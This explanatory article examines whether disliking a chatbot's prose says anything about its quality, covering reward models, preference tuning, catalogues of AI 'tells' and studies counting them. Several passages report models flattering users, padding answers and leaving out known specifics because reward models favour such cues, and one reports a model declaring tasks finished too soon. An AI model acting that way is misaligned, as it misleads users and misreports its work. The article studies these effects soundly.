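# Critics' objections to AI prose, and whether disliking a model's style says anything about its quality

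## What does it mean to judge a model by its prose?

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and their output now appears in emails, essays, news articles and political speeches. Many readers dislike this writing because they find it generic, long-winded, over-cautious or mannered. They call the worst of it "slop", a pejorative for text that seems machine-made, low in value and unwanted. (Merriam-Webster and the American Dialect Society both chose "slop" as word of the year for 2025.) Some critics also argue that a model that writes this badly probably isn't much good at its other work either. Whether that inference is sound depends on what the reader is complaining about and what "good" means for a model.

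### One answer and three complaints

Take an invented case. A cook has a recipe that calls for 200°C and an oven whose dial shows only gas marks, the numbered settings on British gas ovens. The cook asks a chatbot where to set the dial and gets this:

> Great question! Baking isn't just about temperature, it's about trust. 200°C is roughly 350°F, though every oven has its own personality, so take some time to get to know yours.

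One reader can't stand the gushing opening or the slogan about trust. That complaint is about **style**, meaning a text's word choice, sentence patterns, length, formatting and tone. Another reader points out that 200°C is about 392°F, so an oven set to 350°F would be more than 20 Celsius degrees too cool. That complaint is about **content**, meaning the claims, reasons and instructions in a text, which can be checked for truth and relevance. The cook complains that the oven dial doesn't show Fahrenheit, so the answer fails in its **function**, which is to do what its reader needs.

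Each fault can be fixed without fixing the others. Cutting the first two sentences would improve the style, but the number would still be wrong. Even with the right number, the cook still couldn't set the oven. An answer that kept the line about trust and then gave "gas mark 6" would be irritating to read, but it would be correct and tell the cook everything they wanted to know.

Researchers who test text-generating software make a similar distinction between form and content. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021) is a questionnaire on which they record how they ran an experiment with human judges. For each quality they asked about, they must mark whether it concerns the output's form, its content, or both. Grammaticality concerns only form, since a sentence can be grammatical and still be false or nonsensical, while preservation of meaning concerns only content. The questionnaire also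 has an option for quality relative to the input, which is closer to function. For example, "gas mark 6" is a good answer only if the cook asked how hot the oven should be.

Everyday complaints about AI prose seldom specify whether the fault is in the style or the content. In the Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters*, Alex Mahadevan, who directs a media literacy programme at the Poynter Institute, says most editors would shake their heads at AI text "because it is empty". Emptiness is a fault of content that rewording can't fix, even though the complaint sounds like one about prose. Some phrases can be judged on both style and content. The line about every oven having its own personality is twee, but it also makes a roughly true claim, since ovens do vary.

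### What "quality" can mean

"Quality" is as ambiguous as the complaints. It can refer to one text, such as the oven answer, or to what a model usually writes, and one bad text is weak evidence about the model's usual writing. In *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) define a verbal tic as a recurrent expression or pattern "only weakly tied to local communicative need". To identify one, an observer must see it repeatedly across comparable contexts or within a long conversation, so a screenshot of one silly sentence isn't enough.

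Factual accuracy is how often the model's claims are true, and usefulness is how often its answers meet the needs of the people who asked. Capability is what a model can do on tasks whose results someone can score without considering how the answer reads, such as writing a program that runs or a proof that is valid. A very capable model can still be of little use to a person who can't follow its explanations.

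A user can dislike a model's prose and still value its work. Wu and colleagues describe a September 2026 discussion on V2EX, a Chinese forum, in which a user attacked the coined expressions and convoluted sentences of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model but praised several technical jobs it had completed. The user may be right about the prose, but that doesn't change the assessment of the work. One forum thread can't show how common this combination is. Wu and colleagues recommend that evaluators score task completion and readability separately.

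In a better-known case, OpenAI said at the launch of GPT-5.2 that the model beat all existing ones by a substantial margin across a wide range of tasks, with particularly strong results in professional knowledge work, coding and mathematical reasoning (Fortune, 2025). Within weeks users were calling its writing "unwieldy", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed at a town hall for developers, according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*. He said OpenAI had put most of its effort into making the model "super good at intelligence, reasoning, coding, engineering", a remark that Futurism's *Regression to Mean* quotes at more length. Altman had an obvious interest in presenting a fault as a side effect of a strength, but he was still admitting a defect in OpenAI's own product, and the admission fits what users had noticed.

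The reception of GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 was similar, but most of the reported complaints concerned function rather than prose. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reports that the model drew level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on an index that merges many benchmarks, yet user feedback was mostly negative. Altman again granted that the company had work to do on making its models "nice to work with". The early testers in Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*, encountered confusing responses, unproductive loops and tasks that the model declared finished too soon. Mowshowitz's main criticism is that Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. Treating all these complaints as dislike of Astra's writing would dismiss a serious practical fault as a matter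 of taste.

Specialists also blur these senses. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 3,334 conference papers on text generation. They needed 117 categories to sort the criteria used in those papers. They also found that researchers commonly use general-purpose automatic scores as a broad proxy for quality, without specifying which aspect of the text the score should measure.

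People once had some excuse for conflating form and content. The linguist Tom Juzek told the Reuters Institute that people "were too quick to make the link" between the two, and that ChatGPT broke it. Juzek is talking about polished prose, which no longer gives any assurance that the content is sound. The critics instead infer bad content from bad prose. That inference could hold even if good prose guarantees nothing, but it needs its own evidence.

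### How developers build chat models and compare them

A model first learns from a large amount of text, mostly from the web. The developer's software has it repeatedly predict the next token (a word or part of a word) and adjusts its internal numbers to make the correct prediction more likely. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not yet answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example using the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B supplies George W. Bush, then goes on to mention Jeb Bush, John McCain and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, a model that has had further training, gives only the name and the dates of Bush's two terms. Both models supply the fact, but the base model adds text that the reader doesn't need.

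Developers call that further training post-training, and Lambert divides it into three parts. In instruction tuning, the model learns the habit of answering from examples of questions with good answers. In preference tuning, it learns which answers people prefer; Lambert describes this part as largely about style, with a smaller gain in capability. In the newest part, the model attempts a maths problem or a piece of code and receives a reward if a program verifies that the answer is correct or the code passes its tests.

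Preference tuning needs far more judgments than people can supply by hand, so developers train a second model to imitate them. This is the reward model. People look at two answers to the same request and pick one, and from many such picks the reward model learns to give any answer a single number, *r*. The standard formula links the numbers to the picks:

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

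If the two numbers are equal, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 50%. If A is ahead by 1, it is 73%, and if A is ahead by 2, it is 88%. The developer then trains the chat model to produce answers that earn high numbers. Lecture slides from UT Austin call the reward model "a cheap stand-in for human preference". The chat model will tend to produce more of whatever the reward model rewards, including style.

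One part of the process mainly shapes how answers read, while another raises scores on maths and code, and a company can put more effort into one than the other. This helps explain a case like GPT-5.2. But the effects of the two parts overlap. Lambert thinks that people who regard post-training as cosmetic are wrong, and points out that preference tuning done well also raises scores on popular evaluations.

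People mainly compare finished models using benchmarks and preference votes. In a benchmark, every model attempts the same tasks, and a marking scheme or a program determines which results are correct. On Arena, the best-known voting site, users choose between two anonymous models' answers to the same request, and the site's operators convert the votes into a ranking. Benchmark results are evidence about capability, whereas a vote records which answer somebody liked, and the voter may be responding to accuracy, tone, length or all of them at once.

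Human preferences can disagree with other measures of a model's quality. In a 2022 experiment by Ouyang and colleagues, described in the UT Austin slides, people preferred the answers of InstructGPT, a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion but no post-training. Lambert quotes the developers of Alibaba's early Qwen models, who found that a round of preference tuning improved the models' results with human judges but worsened their benchmark scores. Neither case shows that voters are usually wrong. InstructGPT may well have been more useful for the requests in that experiment, despite being smaller.

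### Dislike as a diagnostic test

Bad prose is a sign of a bad answer, as some critics claim, only if bad answers are badly written more often than good ones are. The same is true of a blood test, which is evidence of disease only if sick patients test positive more often than healthy ones. How strong the evidence is depends on how much more often this happens.

In an invented example, a model gives 100 answers, of which 30 are wrong. Readers dislike the style of 18 of the 30 wrong answers and 28 of the 70 right ones. Of the 46 disliked answers, 39% are wrong, compared with 30% of all answers (the base rate). Knowing that readers disliked an answer's style therefore raises the estimated chance that it is wrong by nine percentage points.

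The usual measure of a test's strength is the likelihood ratio, which is the rate of positive results among the bad cases divided by the rate among the good ones. Here that is 18/30 divided by 28/70, or 0.6 divided by 0.4, which is 1.5. *The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation* (Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh, 2019) connects the ratio to Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Multiplying the odds before the test by the ratio gives the odds after a positive result. The odds that an answer is wrong start at 30 to 70, or 0.43, and rise to 0.64, which is a probability of 39%, as before.

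The table sets this example beside two others, also invented, with the same 30 wrong and 70 right answers.

| Wrong answers disliked | Right answers disliked | Likelihood ratio | Share of disliked answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 30 | 28 of 70 | 1 | 30% |
| 18 of 30 | 28 of 70 | 1.5 | 39% |
| 30 of 30 | 7 of 70 | 10 | 81% |

If the ratio is 1, readers dislike right and wrong answers equally often, so their dislike carries no information about accuracy, however strong it is. If the ratio is 10, a disliked answer is probably wrong, and the reader should check it before relying on it. *Logistic regression and other statistical tools in diagnostic biomarker studies* gives a rough guide for medical tests, in which a ratio between 1 and 2 means a minimal increase in the likelihood of disease and a ratio above 10 means a large and often conclusive one. By that standard, a ratio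 of 1.5 is weak evidence. A reader who threw out every disliked answer in the example would lose 28 right ones and keep 12 wrong ones.

The more accurate a model is, the stronger the evidence from its prose has to be before anyone should conclude that a particular answer is wrong. If the model gets only 2 answers in 100 wrong and the ratio stays at 1.5, a disliked answer is wrong about 3% of the time. Even a ratio of 10 would raise that only to about 17%.

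Dislike of style is a reliable guide to quality to the extent that its likelihood ratio is well above 1 and stays there across different readers, tasks and models. Each ratio applies to only one sense of quality. We can't infer the ratio for unhelpful answers from a ratio of 1.5 for factual errors. We can't infer the ratio for capability from it either, because that ratio is calculated by counting models rather than answers. It is how often readers dislike the prose of weak models, divided by how often they dislike the prose of strong ones.

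The count also has to be limited to dislike that readers formed without knowing whether the answer was right. Someone who knows that 200°C isn't 350°F may well find the line about trust more grating because of the mistake. In that case the error caused the dislike, so the dislike didn't predict the error.

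## What do critics object to, and do models write that way?

Critics of AI prose in 2025 and 2026 repeatedly objected to nine habits, and the table gives an example of each. Most of the examples come from Wikipedia's Signs of AI writing, where volunteer editors collect passages they attribute to chatbots. The greeting in the last row is one that Yuen (2025) keeps finding in press releases (*How can you tell if something's been written by ChatGPT?*). The Wikipedia editors made up the titan of industry example as an illustration, and the sentence about remote work is also invented.

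| Complaint | Example |
|---|---|
| Stock words | "drawing from the rich tapestry of Arab, Indian, and Italian flavours" |
| "Not X but Y" | "Kusama's self-portrait is not a mirror but a portal" |
| Groups of three | "contemporary values, modern aesthetics, and digital animation technology" |
| Em dashes | "The issue here isn't just sourcing—it's framing." |
| Inflated significance | On a town's name: "This etymology highlights the enduring legacy of the community's resistance" |
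| Padding | On a fish that nobody has assessed for conservation: "the general health of the Lake Malawi ecosystem is crucial" |
| Reflexive balance | "Remote work offers flexibility, but it also presents challenges." |
| Blandness | "a revolutionary titan of industry", in place of "inventor of the first train-coupling device" |
| False warmth | "I hope this note finds you well!" |

### What the critics argue

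A stock word can bother a reader simply because it suggests that no person wrote the text. The University of Western Australia's *Can you teach yourself to detect AI writing?* argues that readers could once assume a human author and now can't. It calls "quietly" a significant giveaway, but adds that no single word is conclusive and that readers should look for recurring habits. This argument is about who wrote a text and doesn't address whether the text is good.

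The "not X but Y" pattern has attracted more detailed criticism. Boggia (2026), in *Artificial Epanorthosis*, uses its classical name, epanorthosis, which means correcting what one has just said. In one example, "We do not sell products. We build experiences", the first sentence denies something plain so that the second can offer something grander. Boggia accepts the figure itself, which Cicero used to good effect, but objects to using it in the wrong place. An emphatic correction may suit a keynote speech, but it grates in a hospital discharge summary. Sam Kriss of the New York Times Magazine has pointed out how often models rely on sentence patterns like this one. According to Supercar Blondie's *These are the dead giveaways you can use*, the pattern is so frequent and evenly spaced in AI text that anyone who has noticed it once sees it everywhere.

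Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, tried to find out what makes "rather than", a close relative of the pattern, annoying. They are researchers in natural language processing (NLP) who had grown tired of the phrase in the papers they were reviewing. Some reviewers had complained that it was a sign of declining quality. Zamaraeva and colleagues suspected that the annoying uses reject a straw man, a position that no competent person in the field holds. One of their examples is "meaningful signals rather than artifacts". Nobody sets out to find artifacts, so the second half flatters the writers without telling the reader anything.

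Two of the researchers labelled 1,000 uses as annoying or legitimate without knowing which papers they came from. A GPT-6 model then rated, on a five-point scale, how favourably the passages presented the accepted and rejected options. The two ratings differed by about two points in the annoying uses and about one point in the legitimate ones. Other people also judged the rejected option to be a straw man more often in the annoying uses, though they agreed poorly on which ones were straw men. So the objection to the phrasing was partly an objection to content, because the phrase implied that somebody might have wanted the rejected option.

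Wikipedia's *Signs of AI writing* similarly argues that groups of three make a superficial analysis look more comprehensive. The programmer Simon Willison objects to a variant in which every item is a denial. His *LLM cliché highlighter* (2026) describes his frustration at an article full of "no fluff, no filler, no jargon" and releases a tool that highlights ten such patterns. Although he dislikes the way models write, he had one, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, write the tool's code.

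The Wikipedia editors' main argument covers both blandness and inflated significance. They reason that a model drifts towards what is statistically common, so it tends to replace specific facts, which are rare, with flattering generalities. The subject becomes "simultaneously less specific and more exaggerated". They compare this to someone shouting ever louder about a portrait while it fades from a photograph into a sketch. This is a complaint about missing information, and deleting the word "revolutionary" wouldn't restore a lost fact such as the train coupling.

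In The Algorithmic Bridge's *10 Signs of AI Writing That 99% of People Miss*, a self-described writer and AI enthusiast argues that people treat every em dash as proof of AI because that is easy, and that the better signs lie beneath the surface. The list covers words (a "harmless filter"), sentences (an "equivocation seesaw") and whole texts ("length over substance"). Determining whether balance and length make answers worse requires separate evidence about readers and errors.

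Yuen's complaint is about sincerity. Besides the chipper press releases, Yuen mentions a perfectly crafted text message from a friend whose grammar is normally awful. Such a message could be true and well written and still be off-putting, because the polish isn't the friend's.

### Wikipedia's guide and its warnings

The fullest catalogue of these habits is Wikipedia's Signs of AI writing, the field guide of WikiProject AI Cleanup, a group of editors who look for undisclosed AI text. It lists words to watch, shows each habit in real, dated edits, and covers formatting faults as well as prose. The guide is only advice, but Wikipedia does have a rule that allows the quick deletion of unmistakably AI-generated pages. Only the most objective signs count towards deletion under that rule, and a high score from an AI detector doesn't.

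The editors warn that plenty of human writing shows the same signs, because models learned from human writing, including Wikipedia, and that some signs may not indicate AI writing outside Wikipedia. FlowingData's *Signs of AI writing on Wikipedia* (2025) quotes an earlier version of the editors' page, in which they reassured contributors that "No one is taking your em-dashes away".

The editors also ask people not to treat the signs as the thing to fix, because the signs can point to more serious, less visible problems, and tidying up the prose could make those harder to detect. One of their examples is a sentence added in August 2025 to an article about a pancake restaurant in Adelaide. It puffed up the restaurant by claiming that news coverage of incidents nearby underscored its role as a well-known late-night venue, and it cited a reference that did not exist. But the editors chose their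 examples to illustrate faults, so we can't tell from the page how often inflated prose comes with a false reference, or how often plain prose does.

They also warn editors that their own judgment may be unreliable. In a study of German theses that the page cites, people correctly recognised 57% of the AI texts and 64% of the human ones. In another study, experienced users of AI identified 90% of AI texts and wrongly accused only 3.3% of human ones. The page lists perfect grammar, formal prose and "bland" or "robotic" prose as ineffective indicators of AI text, though blandness may well be a fault.

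### Do the counts support the critics?

The Economist tested the complaints in July 2026, in "How to spot AI writing". As quoted by Gruber (2026), the magazine's journalists gave ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok AI-generated summaries of its articles and asked them to write their own versions without consulting the web. They then compared the human and AI versions across 55,940 sentences and 1.2 million words. To avoid mistaking the magazine's house style for a sign of human writing, they made a second comparison with articles from three American news organisations, including CNN and the Washington Post. The Wikipedia editors cite the study to support their entries on "deep dive", both kinds of "not X but Y", and groups of three. The study tests phrasing better than blandness, because a model working from a summary has few reported details to include.

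Reinhart and colleagues (2025), whose study Boggia summarises, compared the grammar and rhetoric of matched human and model texts. The models' writing differed systematically from people's, and the difference didn't disappear in larger models. This supports the general complaint that AI has a recognisable style, but it doesn't show that models overuse every habit on the critics' list in every kind of writing.

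Boggia's counts show why genre matters. Boggia asked Claude models of three sizes to write short texts in several genres, using prompts that didn't mention rhetoric. A program then counted "not X, but Y", "not only X but Y" and the two-sentence version. The table gives the number per 10,000 words.

| Genre | People | Claude models |
|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia articles | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Journalism | 2.4 | 2.0 |
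| Academic abstracts | 3.6 | 7.8 |
| Fiction | 7.5 | 4.1 |
| Informal questions and answers | 8.2 | 1.3 |
| Argumentative essays | 17.2 | 22.0 |
| Speeches | 14.9 | 33.5 |

The models used the figure about twice as often as people in speeches and about a sixth as often in informal answers. Only those two differences were statistically significant at the usual threshold, and Boggia says neither would remain significant after correcting for the seven tests run. The samples are small, with 17 to 28 model passages per genre, and the human speeches date from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries.

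The counting program is also a problem. When people checked an Italian version by hand, 82% of its hits in model text were genuine, but only 17% of those in human text were. If the English version is equally unreliable, correcting for its errors would lower the human rate for informal answers from 8.2 to about 1.4 and the models' rate from 1.3 to about 1.1, so the underuse would nearly vanish. The overuse in speeches would grow to roughly elevenfold. The evidence that models overuse the figure in speeches is therefore stronger than the evidence that they underuse it anywhere.

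The evidence is much stronger for "rather than", which Boggia's program didn't count. Zamaraeva and colleagues compared 4,744 NLP papers from 2019 with 1,821 from 2026. Use of the phrase rose about sevenfold, from 0.13 to 0.99 per 1,000 words. Over the same period, the plain substitute "instead of" fell by about a third and "as opposed to" by more than two thirds, so a general fashion for drawing contrasts probably doesn't explain the rise.

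In a test of how models write on their own, several wrote whole papers from the titles and abstracts of real ones. For 200 papers from 2019, the human originals contained 0.11 uses of "rather than" per 1,000 words. GPT-5.6 Sol's versions contained 1.62 and GPT-6 Sol's contained 1.98, or about one every 500 words. Three Claude models, working from a subset of these papers, produced between 0.72 and 0.89. GPT-4o, from 2024, produced 0.08, slightly less than the human originals. The complaint is accurate for recent commercial models but was wrong for at least one widely used older model.

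Most of these uses are harmless when read one at a time. The two labellers, who seldom agreed on which uses were annoying, objected to 11.5% and 8.3% of those from 2026. But the typical 2026 paper contains six. If each has an independent 11.5% chance of annoying a reader, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.885⁶, or 52%. The labellers also helped write the study and expected the recent papers to annoy them, though they couldn't act on that expectation for particular sentences because they didn't know the sources.

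Word counts in published text show how far the habits have spread, but the text mixes human and machine writing. Kobak and colleagues (2025; also summarised by Boggia) searched more than 15 million biomedical abstracts for words that became unusually common after 2022. They estimated that authors had used a language model on at least 13.5% of the abstracts from 2024, and on about 40% in some subsets.

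Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, did something similar for the web at the Pew Research Center, using 490,000 English-language pages. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release, they compared rates per 10,000 words in early 2023 and early 2026:

- Em dashes rose from 5.8 to 11.2.
- Oxford commas (the comma before "and" in a list) rose from 34.0 to 55.5.
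- A list of 27 typical AI words and phrases, including "delve" and "tapestry" but also ordinary words such as "key", rose from 11.9 to 26.0.
- "It's not just X, it's Y" rose from 0.9 to 2.4.

The last of these nearly tripled but is still rare, at about one use in every 4,200 words. Most of the rise in AI vocabulary had happened by the second half of 2023, and the rate dipped slightly in 2026. Em dashes were no more common in late 2024 than in early 2023, but then more than doubled. Bestvater and colleagues stress that none of these features proves that a particular page was written by AI. Some of the increase may come from people who have picked up the habits from chatbots.

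### How quickly the tells change

A tell is a word, phrase or pattern that is much more common in AI text than in comparable human text. The word lists in Wikipedia's "Signs of AI writing" show that some tells are short-lived. "Delve", "tapestry" and "testament" are on the list for GPT-4, which covers 2023 to mid-2024. "Delve" became less frequent later in 2024 and dropped off sharply in 2025. The list for GPT-6, from mid-2026, includes "quietly", "steady" and "matters", and the editors add that recent text has shorter sentences with more full stops and commas. In October 2026, the editors named the five most common signs in new AI text: leftover formatting codes, AI-written edit summaries, disclaimers about the availability of sources, vague phrases such as "associated with", and a canned emphasis on media coverage. Em dashes and stock vocabulary were not among them.

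*AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), a study by the marketing agency Graphite, has the most detailed counts by model version. It compares 10,000 human articles from before ChatGPT with 90,000 articles that nine models wrote on the same topics. Graphite sells search-optimisation services and published the study itself, so it has a commercial interest in attracting attention, but it has also released the articles and data for download.

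They found that GPT-6 Astra uses em dashes 88% less often than the human writers did, and a set of well-known signs of AI prose, such as "delve" and "landscape", 29% less often. But it uses corrective phrases such as "rather than" and "not just" about 12 times as often. That agrees with what Zamaraeva and colleagues found in research papers with a different GPT-6 model. A reader who looks for em dashes to identify AI prose would take much of Astra's output for human writing.

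Other developers' models have different habits. Claude Opus 5 uses em dashes about as often as people do, but it uses the frame "less like a … and more like" about 105 times as often. The ratio is this large partly because people seldom write the phrase, so it may not stand out in every article. Gemini 3.1 Pro uses intensifiers such as "absolutely" and "highly" 13 times as often as people do. Of the tells Druck identified across all the models, 65% are specific to a single developer's family of models.

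A new version doesn't necessarily write more like a person, either. Druck counted about 3,700 tells in Astra's articles, slightly more than in GPT-5.6 Sol's, and only 45% of the tells found in either model appeared in both. In overall word choice, Claude Opus 5 is closer to human writing than Opus 4 was, while Astra is further from it than GPT-4.1 was. Developers may have suppressed the most discussed tells, but the counts don't show whether they did so on purpose. The study also predates GPT-6.2 Astra. A complaint about how "AI" writes can therefore be checked only if it gives a model and a date.

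### Human writers under suspicion

People wrote this way before machines did, and some now have to defend themselves against accusations of using AI. In *When it comes to writing, LLMs have won*, the blogger lcamtuf reports that two people have accused the blog of this and expects more accusations. lcamtuf thinks that no single tell separates machines from people, and that readers instead recognise the persona ChatGPT adopts when asked for an essay without further instructions. That persona's essays all resemble each other, just as one person's do.

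An experiment by Boggia fits this account. Boggia asked Claude models for Italian texts, then repeated the request with one extra line telling them to write affirmatively and avoid the "not X but Y" construction. The construction's frequency fell by 72% in speeches and 70% in argumentative essays. Since one line of instruction can reduce the habit this much, it is a poor guide to what a model is able to write, although most readers will still see the default style.

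Suspicion also falls on people who write in a second language. At The Algorithmic Bridge, a Brazilian reader replied to the claim that AI text favours words from Latin. The reader explained that English words of Latin origin come more easily to a Portuguese speaker, to whom "paradise" seems more everyday than "haven". The same reader had concluded from the em dashes that AI had written part of the article, but judged the content separately and didn't object, "since the substance is good". The conclusion about AI may have been wrong, since it relied on the shortcut that the author had criticised.

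The detection rates on Wikipedia's page suggest how often such accusations would be correct. The people in the thesis study accused 57% of the AI texts and 36% of the human ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.6. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI authorship on 10% of web pages in July 2026. If readers with a ratio of 1.6 judged a set of texts, 10% of which came from AI, only about 15% of their accusations would be correct. The experienced users, with a ratio of about 27, would be correct about 75% of the time.

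Mistaken accusations can do harm. The Wikipedia editors say that false ones drive away new contributors, and the publisher Hachette withdrew the horror novel *Shy Girl* in March 2026 on suspicion of AI use. Some writers are reportedly avoiding the suspect words. *Machine Speech, Human Speech* (Mezeklieva, 2026) investigates this reaction as a way language models change human language. If enough people give up a word, the writing of those who keep using it will look more like a machine's.

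## Why do models write this way?

A model might write "rather than" every 500 words because it can't build any other kind of contrast, or because training happened to reward the phrase. The first cause would be a limit on what the model can do, but the second would have very little to do with what it knows. In Boggia's experiment, one line of instruction removed most of the "not X but Y" constructions, which suggests that the habit comes from training. The best-documented way that training creates such habits is preference tuning, in which the chat model learns to get high scores from a reward model.

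### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Suppose raters compare pairs of equally correct answers, one long and one short, and choose the long one 55% of the time. The standard formula for reward models converts that preference into a score difference of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2, in favour of the long answer. This difference accurately reflects the raters' slight preference for longer answers.

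A long answer always earns 0.2 more, so training the chat model on the score alone would push it towards writing long answers every time. To avoid such extremes, developers usually subtract a penalty when the model departs from the way it wrote before. A number called β sets the strength of the penalty, and the best trade-off between score and penalty has a known formula:

odds of a long answer after training = odds before training × e^(0.2/β)

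If the model wrote long answers half the time before training, then with β at 1 it writes them 55% of the time afterward, which matches how often the raters chose them. With β at 0.1 it writes them 88% of the time, and with β at 0.05 it writes them 98% of the time, even though the raters preferred the short answer in 45% of pairs.

The example assumes that nothing about a question predicts when raters will want the short answer. If raters prefer short answers to simple questions and detailed answers to hard ones, a good reward model could learn the difference, and the chat model would vary the length of its answers accordingly.

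In some early experiments, the reward model learned little besides a preference for longer answers. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examined WebGPT, a collection of human judgments on answers to open-ended questions, in which the longer answer won 55.7% of the time. Among answers to the same question, the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Preference tuning lengthened the average answer from 100 tokens to 230, and when only answers of similar length were compared, 2% of the gain in reward remained. On technical questions from Stack Exchange, 53% remained, so length explained less of the gain there.

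Singhal and colleagues also tried balancing the WebGPT data so that longer answers had no advantage. The correlation with length disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Balancing worked well on the Stack Exchange data, where the chat model's answers became shorter and AI judges preferred them to answers from a model trained with ordinary preference tuning. These were small models from 2023, and later reward models are better, but the mechanism is the same.

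### Five cues that mislead reward models

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models favour five cues more than people do: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. Ordinary answers differ in many ways at once, so the researchers built pairs that differed mainly in one cue. They had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to add the cue, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites, so any quirks from GPT-4o's rewriting should have appeared in both.

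They made 100 pairs for each cue, had three people judge each pair, and took the majority view. Four reward models, all trained on the same public preference dataset, scored the same pairs. On average, a reward model's scores conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. For jargon and vagueness, they conflicted in more than half, which is about the rate expected by chance.

The reward models chose the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while people chose it in only 33.7%. They chose the version with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, compared with 20.9% for people, so the reward models showed little preference either way about jargon, while people disliked it. The reward models chose the more structured version in 89.5% of pairs, and people chose it about as often, which made structure the feature with the least disagreement of the five.

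The training data partly explains this. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from that collection, people chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when the other had none. They chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other had none, about as slight a preference as in the invented example. Jargon may have accompanied better answers without being why people chose them. When Bharadwaj and colleagues isolated jargon, people mostly rejected it, but the reward models had already learned to associate it with preferred answers.

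To teach the reward models the opposite, they found training pairs in which neither answer showed a cue, had GPT-4o add the cue to the answer that people had rejected, and trained the models further on the altered pairs. For each cue, the table shows a phrase from their sample answers about exercise and how the further training changed how often the reward models disagreed with people.

| Cue | Phrase from the answer with the cue | Change in disagreement (percentage points) |
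|---|---|---|
| Length | "notable reductions in cortisol levels associated with stress" | −3.4 |
| Structure | "1) Better heart health, 2) Stronger bones, 3) Mood elevation" | +4.7 |
| Jargon | "promotes adipocyte lipolysis for BMI normalization" | −17.0 |
| Sycophancy | "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" | +3.8 |
| Vagueness | "supports health, and enhances well-being" | −22.7 |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on a general test of reward models barely changed. With only 100 pairs per cue, only the improvements for jargon and vagueness are hard to attribute to chance. The researchers tested the repaired reward models but didn't use them to train a chat model, so we don't know how much its prose would have improved.

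Vagueness is the weakest test of style among the five, because the instructions to GPT-4o asked for a vague version without much detail and a precise one with more depth, so the pairs also differed in content. (The three people who judged these pairs were the researchers themselves, because the questions needed expertise.) But the difference in content also makes the result more worrying, because a reward model that doesn't value specifics can train a chat model to leave out facts it knows, which makes its answers worse.

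### Why "delve"?

Preference tuning may also explain the stock words. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), by Tom Juzek and Zina Ward, considered several possible causes, including the training algorithm, the model's settings and human feedback, but didn't determine how much each contributed. Juzek and Ward then tested human feedback in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025). They took the first halves of 9,853 biomedical abstracts from 2020 and had two versions of a small Llama model, one from before post-training and one from after, write the rest. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base model's text and 51.4 times in the post-trained model's. "Underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9. The post-trained model used 814 words significantly more than the base model did, and 813 of them were also more common in its text than in the human originals.

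This comparison can't isolate preference tuning, because the second model had also had instruction tuning and safety training. So Juzek and Ward recruited 400 participants from countries in the Global South, where technology companies often hire raters, and showed them pairs of abstracts of similar length, one with many more of the suspect words. They excluded nearly half the participants, mostly for failing attention checks. In the remaining 4,039 ratings, people chose the abstract with more suspect words 52.4% of the time. That preference is slight, but with β at 0.05, the formula above would turn a model's even split between the two kinds of abstract into 87% for the preferred kind.

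The experiment didn't test "delve". There had already been a backlash against the word, so the researchers excluded every abstract containing any of 21 notorious AI words. People chose the suspect version 46.6% of the time when it included "nuanced", compared with 54.5% when it didn't. The researchers hadn't planned that comparison, but it may mean that raters turn against a word once they notice it.

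### Does averaging over raters favour safe prose?

Joe Stech, who edits an annual science-fiction anthology, argues in Pangram's *The Information Theory Behind Why AI Writing Sucks* (2026) that AI prose is bland because distinctive writing divides raters. (Pangram makes software for detecting AI text.) One rater might give a distinctive response 5 out of 5 and another give it 2, while both give a "sterile, symmetrical, heavily hedged response" a 4. Training then favours the safe text, he says, because its scores vary less.

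In his example, though, the safe text's higher average, 4 against 3.5, is enough to make it win. If the distinctive text had scored 5 and 3, the averages would be equal and training for the highest average reward would favour neither. The example is even weaker with preference votes. The first rater would vote for the distinctive text and the second for the safe one, so a reward model would learn to score them equally.

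Stech's conclusion is more plausible if most raters dislike any given distinctive voice. If two out of three raters prefer the safe text, the reward model scores it higher, and optimisation can nearly eliminate the distinctive text, even if the third rater loved it. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) cites work by Slocum and colleagues showing that preference training can amplify dominant preferences in this way. Stech predicts that chat models' output would be closer to corporate communications than to literary fiction, but he says he hasn't tested this.

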